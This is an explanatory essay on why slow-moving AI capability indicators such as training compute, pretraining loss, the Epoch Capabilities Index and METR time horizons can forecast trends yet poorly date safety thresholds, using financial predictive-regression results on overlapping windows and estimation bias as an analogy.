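# Why slow-moving AI capability indicators may forecast trends yet fail to time thresholds

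## What does it mean to forecast a trend but miss a date?

A slow-moving indicator is a quantity that changes little from one measurement to the next. Examples include the dividend yield of a stock market, the amount of computing used to train the largest AI models, and those models' scores on standard tests. People can therefore draw a line through past values and form a reasonable view of where the quantity is heading. AI developers and independent evaluators now do this routinely, partly to learn how fast AI is improving and partly in the hope of knowing when a model will be able to do something dangerous, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon.

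These are separate tasks. Someone may know that a quantity is rising, and roughly how fast, without knowing when a particular event will follow.

Share prices are a familiar example. When they are high relative to company earnings, returns over the next ten years or so have tended to be low. The economist Robert Shiller's ratio divides the price of US shares by their average inflation-adjusted earnings over the previous ten years. It passed its 1929 peak in 1997 and kept climbing. People who bought at the end of 1999 lost money over the following decade, even with dividends, so the high ratio correctly indicated poor returns. But it gave no indication that the market would turn in March 2000, and anyone who sold in 1997 for fear of a crash missed more than two years of rising prices.

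In a similar case from AI, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published a record in November 2026 of how well the company's models predict text they have not seen, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The prediction error had been falling since 2022, from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. A model at about 0.76 then started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to a short summary of the announcement, overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI's staff could watch the error fall, but it is unclear whether anyone could have said beforehand that 0.76 was the level to watch for. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, replied that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. His remark is sweeping and comes from a social media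 post, but it accurately describes the difficulty.

### Four indicators of AI progress

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Outsiders usually have to estimate it. One method is to multiply the number of chips by their speed, the length of the training run and the fraction of their capacity actually used. Another, for ordinary language models, is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán, of the research group Epoch AI, estimated in 2024 that the training compute of leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Compute is an input, though, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability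 from the same amount.

Pretraining loss is closer to an output. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first training stage, so lower is better. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Researchers also call this log-perplexity. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 is equivalent to guessing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens at every step, and a loss of 0.76 to guessing among about 2.1.

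OpenAI's loss figures cover 13 models, all tested on the same held-out sample of the company's code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a note for the independent evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures, with loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second training stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's chart although they are almost three years apart. Nearly all of the company's progress in those years came after pretraining, so the loss figures don't capture it.

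The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures the finished model, combining its results on many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into a single score. Anthropic keeps an internal version called AECI. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. In statistical models of this family, the chance that an AI succeeds on an item is σ(a(C − d)), where C is the AI's capability, d is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates strong systems from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. C, d and a take the values that best match the whole table of results. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they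 answer, have improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models on this index and two other measures.

The time horizon is a narrower measure, but anyone can understand its units. It is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures it. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model six times on each task, fits a curve for the chance of success against human time, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The model may need far less time, and it may fail some short tasks and complete some long ones.

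Nguyen and Fithian (2026) review the method statistically in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They count 228 tasks in the current set. For 29% of these, METR had no usable human timing and used an expert's estimate instead. Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's time horizon at about 4 minutes, and METR puts GPT-5's at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Cotra (2026) says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. The newest models are near the limit of what the tasks can measure. METR marks measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

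### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer or government says stronger safeguards are needed. Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks since a 2024 summit in Seoul, and most of the thresholds under discussion come from these documents. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe how a developer should pair a measurable sign of risk with a measurable standard of protection. If the risk reaches the set level, protection must meet the standard, and if it cannot, the developer pauses.

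Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it can give novices (people with only basic relevant training) meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. This threshold is defined by what a person could do with the model's help, without reference to compute, loss, index scores or task length. A forecaster who knew next year's values for all four indicators would therefore still need a separate argument to predict when a model will reach it.

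Some proposed triggers are closer to the indicators. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, suggest that planners should revisit their assumptions once AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own. This trigger is close to a time horizon. Other thresholds are too loose to date even in hindsight. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on how well they define the risk a company will tolerate, and all scored below 25%. Many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition.

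### The predictive regression

Finance has a standard way to write down the link between a slow indicator and a later outcome. A predictive regression is a fitted line that uses an indicator's value now to forecast a later outcome. Economists usually set it beside a second equation for the indicator itself:

r(t+1) = α + βx(t) + u(t+1)

x(t+1) = θ + ρx(t) + v(t+1)

Here r(t+1) is the outcome in the next period, such as next month's return on shares, and x(t) is the current value of the indicator, such as the dividend yield. The constant α is the expected outcome when x is zero, β is how much the expected outcome changes for each unit of x, and u(t+1) is the part of the outcome that the indicator does not account for. In the equation for the indicator, θ is another constant, ρ is the share of today's value that carries over into the next period, and v(t+1) is the unpredictable part of the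 indicator's next value.

The number ρ measures the indicator's persistence, or how strongly the series depends on its own last value. In monthly data, half the effect of a surprise is gone after one month if ρ = 0.5, and after about 34 months if ρ = 0.98. Slow-moving indicators have a ρ close to 1. If ρ is exactly 1, a surprise never fades, and if θ is also positive, the series climbs by θ per period on average. This last case describes training compute or the time horizon (both on a logarithmic scale) more naturally than it describes a dividend yield, which tends to return to its usual range.

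A rough calculation shows how such a line can be useful for forecasting returns over a decade but nearly useless for predicting a date. Suppose shares are so expensive that the expected return is 3 percentage points a year below normal, and that actual yearly returns vary around their expected value with a standard deviation of 18 points. Over one year, the expected shortfall is only a sixth of a standard deviation, so luck will usually matter far more. Suppose also that prices stay high relative to earnings and that each year's luck is independent of the last. Over ten years, the shortfall adds up to 30 points, while the luck partly cancels and its standard deviation grows only to 18 × √10, or about 57 points. The shortfall is now about half a standard deviation, which makes the forecast three times as informative as it was for a single year, though still far from certain. A crash, the event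 people most want to date, is mostly a large negative value of u, which the indicator does not explain.

How good β looks depends on which data one uses to check it. An in-sample test measures how closely the line fits the data used to estimate it, while an out-of-sample test measures how well it forecasts data the forecaster had not seen. In-sample success is easy to achieve, because anyone who tries enough indicators and curves will find one that fits. Predictors of stock returns, for example, mostly did worse on new data than in the samples where researchers found them.

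AI forecasters have also begun to run out-of-sample tests. In its study of acceleration, Epoch AI fitted eight candidate curves to the early part of each series, scored their forecasts of later models, then added one more observation and repeated the exercise. The main test used forecasts up to six months ahead. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on three of the four measures, but several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not pin down a precise growth rate. This is better evidence than a good fit to past data, but the researchers knew in April 2026 that reasoning models had arrived and changed the pace, so they knew to include a curve with a split at that point. A forecaster in mid-2024 did not have that information. The test also scored the level of each series some months ahead, not the date a model would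 cross a threshold.

### Two positions

The blogger foxphilip, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, argues that policymakers should watch the slope of METR's curve more than the current point on it. On this view, if growth continues, it hardly matters whether the best model's true time horizon is 12 hours or 16. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), lends this some support. It allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exactly known, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's stronger professionals tended to take the harder tasks, a possibility that remains untested.

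The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the pace of progress to forecast a date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. They concluded that an AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Before METR's estimate came out, the group's most bullish member had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. A single new estimate of the pace therefore brought the forecast date forward considerably, though METR's range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times.

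Others hold that it is easy to predict that dangerous AI will arrive but hard to predict when. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard. Szilard was the first to foresee nuclear chain reactions, and in 1939 he wrote a letter to warn the United States about nuclear weapons, but he could not have said that the first bomb would be ready for testing in six years. On this view, governments have to be able to act without knowing when dangerous AI will arrive, because the date could be very near.

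Sarma and colleagues take a position between these views. They accept that compute trends and scaling laws (regular relations between the resources put into a model and its performance) have predictive value for near-term decisions. But they advise planners to prepare for a range of futures rather than optimise around one forecast date.

Much of the disagreement is about what the forecast is for. A legislature deciding whether to pay for more AI evaluators can get much of what it needs from the slope alone. A developer who must have safeguards in place before a model can help a novice with a pathogen needs something closer to a date, which also requires knowing that the slope will hold and the indicator level at which the capability will appear. Szilard's example shows that being right about the direction is no evidence of knowing these things. It does not prove that nobody can learn them,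 since he had no measured series to extrapolate.

The comparison between AI indicators and predictors of stock returns is an analogy that still needs testing. It is worth testing because in both fields the series are persistent, the histories contain few independent episodes, and researchers choose among many possible curves after seeing the data. But there are also reasons to doubt it. Investors who notice a pattern in returns can trade on it until it disappears, whereas noticing a trend in training compute doesn't by itself end the trend. A new stock return also arrives every month, so an economist can score the same forecasting rule hundreds of times, while AI crosses any given threshold for the first time only once.

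## Why does a modest error in level become a large error in date?

To date a crossing, a forecaster divides the distance left to travel by the speed of travel. If an indicator stands at x, the threshold is at x* and the slope is μ, the distance is d = x* − x and the time until the crossing is

T = d/μ

Doublings are a convenient unit of distance for time horizons because the trend is roughly straight on a logarithmic scale. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimates when AI would reach a time horizon of 167 hours, about one month of full-time work. METR chose this threshold partly because it could not rule out that a system able to do such tasks would be capable of catastrophic harm. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about 56 minutes. Reaching 167 hours from there takes about 7.5 doublings, or 52 months at seven months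 per doubling. Counting from the model's release in February 2025, that gives mid-2029, which was also the paper's central estimate.

If the estimate of x is wrong by a small amount ε, the distance is wrong by ε and the date by ε/μ. An error in x* has the same effect. When μ is small, a small error in level therefore becomes a large error in date. On a chart, a nearly flat trend line meets the threshold at a shallow angle, so moving either line slightly up or down shifts the crossing a long way sideways.

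The more slowly an indicator moves, the more an error in level shifts the forecast date. When OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling by 0.022 a year, an error of 0.01 in the loss at which some ability appears would have shifted the date by five and a half months. Since February 2026 the loss has been falling by 0.156 a year, so the same error shifts the date by about three weeks.

Errors in the slope work differently. For small errors,

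ΔT ≈ (Δx* − Δx)/μ − T × (Δμ/μ)

where Δ marks the error in each quantity. The first term is the same number of months however far away the threshold is. The second grows with the wait. If the true slope is 10% lower than the estimate, the crossing comes about 10% later than forecast, which is a month for a threshold ten months away and a year for one ten years away.

### Adding random movement

Real indicators don't follow a straight line. A simple way to allow for this is to add a random walk:

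x(t) = x(0) + μt + σW(t)

Here W(t) is a random walk in continuous time whose variance after time t is t, and σ sets the size of the random movement. This is the predictive regression's second equation with ρ = 1. The first-passage time is the date at which x(t) first reaches the threshold. If μ is positive, its probability density is

f(t) = d/(σ√(2πt³)) × exp(−(d − μt)²/(2σ²t))

Statisticians call this the inverse Gaussian distribution. Its mean is d/μ, the same as for the straight line, and its variance is dσ²/μ³. A rough argument explains the cube. By the expected crossing date, d/μ, random movement has given the level a variance of σ²d/μ. Dividing by μ converts level into time, which divides the variance by μ². Halving the slope therefore doubles the expected wait but multiplies the variance by eight and the standard deviation by about 2.8.

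The distribution of crossing dates also has a long tail on the late side, because the crossing cannot happen before today but chance can delay it indefinitely.

Data on older technologies illustrate the size of these timing errors. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modelled the costs of 53 technologies as random walks with a trend. The cost of transistors fell by about 39% a year, with yearly shocks of 0.24 (the standard deviation, in natural logarithms). The cost of black-and-white television sets fell by about 7% a year, with shocks of 0.08. With these numbers, the first-passage formulas give an expected halving time of 9.9 years for the cost of televisions, with a standard deviation of 3.6 years, and 1.4 years for transistors, with a standard deviation of about seven months. Although transistors had shocks three times as large, the standard deviation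 of their halving time is about one-sixth that of televisions, because the slope of their log cost was seven times as steep.

### When the slope is uncertain

The first-passage formulas take μ as known. In practice forecasters estimate it, and dividing by an uncertain number has awkward consequences.

If a threshold is six doublings away and the slope is three doublings a year, give or take one, the central date is two years away and the range is 1.5 to 3 years. The slope is equally uncertain in both directions, but the range extends half a year before the central date and a full year after it. If the slope is three give or take 2.5, the range is about 13 months to 12 years. If it is three give or take three, the slope could be zero, so the range has no upper limit.

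This is an instance of Fieller's problem, named after the statistician Edgar Fieller, who worked out confidence limits for ratios in 1940. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, lists predicting where a fitted line reaches a given value as one example. Franz notes that if the estimated slope is normally distributed, the ratio has no expected value or variance. If a forecaster simulated thousands of slopes and averaged the resulting dates, the average would not converge, because an occasional slope very close to zero would produce an extremely distant date.

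Fieller's solution is to test every candidate date separately. If the errors in distance and slope are independent, a date t stays in the 95% range as long as

|d̂ − μ̂t| ≤ 1.96 × √(s_d² + t²s_μ²)

where d̂ and μ̂ are the estimates and s_d and s_μ their standard errors. The left side is the gap between the forecast level and the threshold at time t, and the right side is how large a gap estimation error could plausibly produce. For distant dates both sides grow in proportion to t. If μ̂ is less than 1.96 × s_μ, the right side grows faster, and the test never rejects a distant date. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) describes the shapes that can result: a lopsided interval in benign cases, and otherwise two separate pieces that each run off to infinity, or the whole line.

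No better method avoids ranges without an end. Leon Gleser and Jiunn Hwang proved in 1987 that any procedure that always gives finite limits for a ratio can fall short of its stated confidence by an arbitrarily large amount. As Franz points out, this applies to the standard bootstrap, in which researchers refit the line to many random resamples of their data and read off the spread. The bootstrap works well when the slope is many standard errors from zero but can badly mislead when the slope is closer to zero.

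Fieller's problem has little effect on METR's time horizons. Using models released since 2023, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. The slope is clearly positive, so the range of dates is finite and only slightly lopsided. The problem matters more for an indicator that has barely begun to move, or for a new slope fitted to only a few models.

For time horizons, the choice of data matters more. The doubling time is 196 days if the trend starts in 2019, 131 days if it starts in 2023 and 89 days if it starts in 2024. The interval for the 2023 estimate, 107 to 161 days, excludes the other two estimates because it covers only the sampling error for a given starting year.

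### A worked example: Claude Opus 4.6

METR published a time horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Cotra gives the estimate as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy." The interval is wide because METR had few tasks left that were difficult for the model. Its suite had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Understanding AI explains that it is hard to put an upper bound on what a model can do without enough tasks that it fails.

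The top of the interval is 12.5 times the bottom, or about 3.6 doublings. Converting this gap to time requires a doubling time, which could reasonably be 3.6 months (midway between METR's estimates for models since 2023 and since 2024) or the long-run figure of seven months. The uncertainty about this one model's level amounts to 13 months at the faster rate and 25 months at the slower one.

Going from 12 hours to the 167-hour threshold takes 3.8 doublings, so the interval is almost as wide as the distance left to cover. The crossing could fall between mid-2026 and summer 2027 at the faster pace, or between late 2026 and around the end of 2028 at the slower one. The early part of both ranges has already passed. But according to a March note by METR (2026), no task in its suite was over 30 hours long, so the suite could not show directly whether any model had reached 167 hours.

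The discussion so far assumes that 167 hours is the right threshold. If the dangerous ability might instead appear anywhere between 50 and 500 hours, that tenfold range is an uncertainty of 3.3 doublings. The widths of the two errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares if the errors are independent, and add in full if they are in the same direction.

| Source of uncertainty | Factor | Doublings | Months, at 3.6 per doubling | Months, at 7 per doubling |
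|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of Opus 4.6 | 12.5 | 3.6 | 13 | 25 |
| Location of the threshold | 10 | 3.3 | 12 | 23 |
| Both, if independent | 30 | 4.9 | 18 | 34 |
| Both, added in full | 125 | 7.0 | 25 | 49 |

The independent case is approximate because the interval for Opus 4.6 extends further above the central estimate than below it. None of these figures allows for uncertainty about the slope.

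Anyone who defines a threshold in terms of real work but watches for it with METR's tasks should allow for an error of at least a factor of ten. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calculates that requiring 80% reliability, where METR requires 50%, delays a threshold by two doublings, or 14 months at the seven-month pace. METR (2026) warned in a January note that time horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that benchmark-based horizons at 80% success were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 18 months even at the faster pace. Naam derived the benchmark-based horizons from ECI scores, so the conversion may account for some of the gap.

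The blog post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* points out that METR's method does not model how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and that 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude as a result. Yet correcting this moves its forecasts by no more than about a year, because the correction changes the level of the trend but not its slope. A year hardly matters to someone asking whether very capable AI is five years away or thirty, but it is the entire lead time for a developer that needs a year to build safeguards.

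The distance to a threshold may also be harder to measure than the number of doublings suggests. Nguyen and Fithian found that the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and then rises steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows how difficulty changes at hundreds of hours. Cotra suggests that very long projects may be mostly bundles of shorter ones, in which case a system that reliably did 80-hour tasks could make continuous progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work. If it did, that system would already be very close to a threshold set at a year of human work, even though the threshold appears to be more than four doublings away.

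### What more data can and cannot fix

A forecast date can be wrong because the indicator is mismeasured, the threshold is misplaced, the slope is misestimated, or the trend later breaks. More data affects each of these errors differently.

Measurement error is the easiest source of error to reduce. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For the earlier model Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, a reduction of 0.9 doublings, or more than three months at the faster pace. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest, and running models on more tasks does not correct a bias in the human times. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, which would move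 a threshold crossing one to two months earlier at the faster pace.

A bias that affects every model equally shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope, so estimates of the doubling time can be fairly stable while the level stays in doubt. Such a bias would not affect the estimated date either if someone had located the threshold using the same tests, because x and x* would then be wrong by the same amount. It does affect the date when the threshold refers to something else, such as what a novice could do with a model's help.

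Locating the threshold requires testing for the dangerous ability itself in models at several levels of the indicator, because more points on the trend line do not show where the threshold is.

More data does help with the slope, within limits. Farmer and Lafond worked out how the squared error of a forecast grows when the forecaster estimates the slope from m past yearly changes and looks τ years ahead. Measured in units of one year's shock variance, and apart from a correction that matters only when m is small, it is

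τ + τ²/m

The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated slope and shrinks as m grows. The τ term comes from future shocks and would remain even if the forecaster knew the slope exactly. For a forecast ten years ahead based on five past changes, slope error contributes 20 and future shocks contribute 10. With 50 past changes, slope error contributes 2, while future shocks still contribute 10.

This formula holds only if the slope was constant throughout the m years. Older AI models may belong to a slower period, and if so, including them makes the estimate look more precise but moves it away from the current pace. New tests can also change the estimated slope. With METR's larger suite, the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks this is probably because the new tasks had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

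No amount of past data removes the risk of a future trend break. In a 2025 paper, METR's researchers randomly perturbed their data 10,000 times for each source of noise and recalculated when the trend would cross 167 hours. The 80% range was about two years wide. But that range left out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks represent real work, which they believed were "responsible for the majority of our uncertainty".

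Even a temporary speedup has a lasting effect on the date. *METR Time Horizons* considers a case in which time horizons double every 3.5 months for two years, then return to doubling every seven. Horizons end up about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been, so models cross every later threshold two years early. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a range from METR of 1.3 to 3 times for how much the pace has increased. If that range is right, a two-year wait at the old pace shrinks to between 8 and 18 months.

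Whether error in the level or the slope matters more depends on how far away the threshold is. With METR's interval of 107 to 161 days per doubling, slope error adds 54 days to the width of the date range for each doubling needed to reach the threshold. The interval for Opus 4.6's level adds about 480 days at the central pace, whatever the distance. The two contributions are equal at about nine doublings, which, starting from 12 hours, corresponds to tasks of more than two and a half working years. For any nearer threshold, uncertainty about the model's current level widens the date range more than sampling error in the slope does.

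### Faster progress and the time to respond

Dividing an error in level by μ converts it to months, so faster progress makes dates more precise. The same interval for Opus 4.6 spans 25 months at the slow pace and 13 at the fast one. But the wait shrinks in the same proportion, so the error relative to the wait is ε/d at any speed. Random movement may increase the relative error, since Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. In the examples above, the standard deviation is 36% of the expected wait for televisions and 41% for transistors.

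Faster progress does not by itself shorten the time needed to respond. Suppose a developer needs 12 months to prepare safeguards. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, the work has to begin when the horizon is about a third of the threshold, but if it doubles every 3.6 months, the work has to begin at a tenth. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 12.5, so a developer relying on that measurement alone could not tell whether a model was at the point where work has to begin or already at the threshold.

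## Why do overlapping windows make a slow predictor look strong?

An indicator can help date an event only if it really predicts something. By the late 1990s, most financial economists believed that dividend yields predicted stock returns, and their best evidence came from long horizons. A standard textbook by John Campbell, Andrew Lo and Craig MacKinlay reported that dividend yields explained at most 2% of the variation in monthly returns, but 14% over two years and 26% over four. Statisticians call this share R².

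A real slow relationship would produce such a rise, because good and bad luck partly cancel over several years. But a persistent indicator with no predictive value can also produce it if the researcher measures returns over windows that share most of their data.

### Counting the same months many times

Fifty years of data contain 600 monthly returns but only ten separate five-year returns. Most researchers therefore start a new five-year window every month, which gives 541 returns. Neighbouring windows share 59 of their 60 months.

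It is easy to work out how closely such windows resemble each other. Suppose monthly returns are independent and each has variance σ². If they are logarithmic returns, a k-month return is the sum of k of them and has variance kσ². Two windows that start j months apart share k − j months, so their covariance is (k − j)σ², and their correlation is

(k − j)/k = 1 − j/k

The correlation between two five-year windows is 0.98 when they start a month apart, 0.8 when they start a year apart, and zero only when they start five years apart.

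Ordinary regression software counts the 541 rows as 541 separate observations. It reports a t-statistic, the estimated slope divided by its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the slope). By convention, a t-statistic beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant, because chance alone would produce one only 5% of the time. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. If only ten of them are really separate, the reported standard error is about seven times too small, and an unremarkable t-statistic of 0.5 becomes 3.7.

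Overlap causes this problem only when the indicator also changes slowly. If the indicator varied randomly from month to month, each month's return would still enter 60 windows, but each window would pair it with an unrelated value of the indicator. With a slow indicator, those 60 values are nearly the same, so one unusual month looks like 60 examples of the same relationship.

Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson (2019), in *Long-Horizon Predictability*, measured how much information the extra windows add. They compared the variance of the slope estimated from overlapping windows with its variance when the windows are separate. If the indicator predicts nothing and has monthly persistence ρ, the ratio of the two is

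1/k + (2/k²) × Σ (k − j)ρʲ, summed over j from 1 to k − 1

Dividing the number of separate windows by this ratio gives the effective sample size. The formula gives these results for five-year returns in 50 years of monthly data:

| Monthly persistence of the indicator (ρ) | Effective number of five-year returns |
|---|---|
| 0 | 600 |
| 0.5 | 205 |
| 0.9 | 37 |
| 0.98 | 14 |
| 0.991 | 12 |
| 1 | 10 |

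The value 0.991 matches the inverse of Shiller's price-earnings ratio. For that indicator, sampling every month raises the effective number of five-year returns from 10 to 12 and of ten-year returns from 5 to 7.

Shiller's own chart shows how easy it is to overlook the overlap. In the 2015 edition of *Irrational Exuberance*, he wrote that 17 new points had joined the 106 already on his chart of ten-year returns. Boudoukh and colleagues (2019) count these as about two new observations. When they redrew the chart from 1883 without overlap, it had 12 points and a correlation of 0.38, which fell to 0.28 when they removed the most extreme point. A similar chart of five-year returns since 1968 had 8 points, and removing one of them cut the correlation from 0.26 to 0.04. With only 12 points, a correlation of 0.38 is just a little more than one standard error from zero.

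### The same luck at every horizon

Researchers often reported results for returns over one, two, three, four and five years, and took the agreement between them as further support. Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw (2008), in *The Myth of Long-Horizon Predictability*, showed that the longer-horizon results add little to the one-year result. They calculated how closely the estimated slopes would move together across samples if dividend yields predicted nothing. With the yearly persistence of dividend yields at about 0.953, the one-year slope would have a correlation of 99% with the two-year slope and 94% with the five-year slope.

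The slopes also grow with the horizon. Suppose that, by chance, a sample shows a slope of b between the indicator and the next month's return. The indicator barely changes in a month, so its slope with the return one month later will be about ρb, then ρ²b, and so on. A k-month return adds up these months, so its expected slope is

b × (1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρᵏ⁻¹) = b × (1 − ρᵏ)/(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.98 and k = 60, the multiplier is (1 − 0.298)/0.02, or about 35. R² is proportional to the square of the slope divided by the variance of the return. Over 60 months, the slope grows by a factor of about 35 and the variance by a factor of 60, so R² grows by a factor of about 35²/60, or 21. An unremarkable one-month R² of 0.5% becomes about 10% at five years, even though the indicator predicts nothing.

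If the one-month relationship were real, its slope would grow by the same multiplier, so the growth cannot show whether the relationship is real.

For a 2005 draft of the paper, Boudoukh and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the published pattern by simulating 75 years of annual data 100,000 times. The simulated returns were unpredictable, but the other features matched US data. The table compares the average simulated results with the actual results for 1926 to 2004. Each figure is a multiple of the one-year result, and the simulated averages exclude samples in which the one-year result was close to zero.

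| Horizon | Slope, simulated | Slope, actual | R², simulated | R², actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.93 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.85 |
| 3 years | 2.80 | 2.98 | 2.88 | 3.07 |
| 4 years | 3.59 | 3.53 | 3.77 | 3.51 |
| 5 years | 4.32 | 3.99 | 4.61 | 4.02 |

In 66% of the simulated samples, the slopes rose or fell steadily across all five horizons. Five independent numbers would do so about one time in 60. The share fell to 6% in the draft's simulations of an indicator with no persistence.

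The actual R² for dividend yields rose from 5% at one year to 21% at five. An indicator with no predictive value that happened to show 5% at one year would be expected to show about 21% at five. The case for dividend yields therefore depends on the one-year result, which few economists had thought impressive.

### Why the estimated slope is too high on average

Sampling error can push a slope in either direction, but for dividend yields there is also a bias that makes the slope too high on average. Stambaugh worked out the size of this bias in *Predictive Regressions* (1999), using the two surprise terms of the predictive regression, u for the return and v for the indicator.

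These surprises are connected because the share price affects both. When prices jump, the return is unexpectedly high, so u is positive. The dividend yield is dividends divided by price, so it falls, and v is negative. The connection can be written as

u(t+1) = φv(t+1) + e(t+1), where φ = Cov(u, v)/Var(v)

and e is the part of the return surprise that has nothing to do with v. For dividend yields φ is negative.

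The usual least-squares estimates of the slope β and the persistence ρ, written with hats, have these errors:

β̂ − β = Σ(x(t) − x̄)u(t+1) / Σ(x(t) − x̄)²

ρ̂ − ρ = Σ(x(t) − x̄)v(t+1) / Σ(x(t) − x̄)²

Here x̄ is the average of the indicator in the sample. Replacing u by φv + e in the first line gives

β̂ − β = φ(ρ̂ − ρ) + a term in e that averages zero

Any bias in the estimate of persistence therefore carries over to the slope. And the estimate of persistence is too low on average. A slow series drifts a long way over decades, but in any one sample it necessarily moves around that sample's own average, so it appears to return to its average more readily than it really does. The statistician Maurice Kendall showed in 1954 that the shortfall is about (1 + 3ρ)/T, where T is the number of observations. Hence

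E[β̂ − β] ≈ −φ(1 + 3ρ)/T

Because φ is negative, the bias is positive, so high dividend yields appear to predict high returns even when they don't. If surprises in the indicator were uncorrelated with surprises in the outcome, φ and the bias would both be zero.

The bias is large in the samples economists have. In the 2005 simulations, the average one-year slope was 0.055, although the true slope was zero. The slope in the actual data was 0.131, so bias could account for about two-fifths of it.

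Longer horizons make the bias larger. Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson (2020), in *Biases in Long-Horizon Predictive Regressions*, extended Stambaugh's formula to overlapping k-month returns. If there is no true predictability, the bias is approximately

−(φ/T) × [k(1 + ρ) + 2ρ(1 − ρᵏ)/(1 − ρ)]

For k = 1, this is Stambaugh's result. For a very persistent indicator, the expression in square brackets is close to 4k, so the bias is about −4φk/T and depends on the horizon as a fraction of the sample. For the logarithm of the dividend-price ratio, φ is close to −1, so the slope for five-year returns in a 50-year sample is biased upward by about 0.4. The five-year slope from 1968 to 2017 was 0.354, and subtracting the estimated bias left −0.034.

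Overlapping windows provide more data than separate ones, but Boudoukh and colleagues (2020) found that the bias was up to about 20% larger with overlapping windows in a 50-year sample. They also simulated five-year returns that an indicator with monthly persistence of 0.95 could not predict. The average R² was still 30% with 25 years of data, 15% with 50 years and 7% with 100 years.

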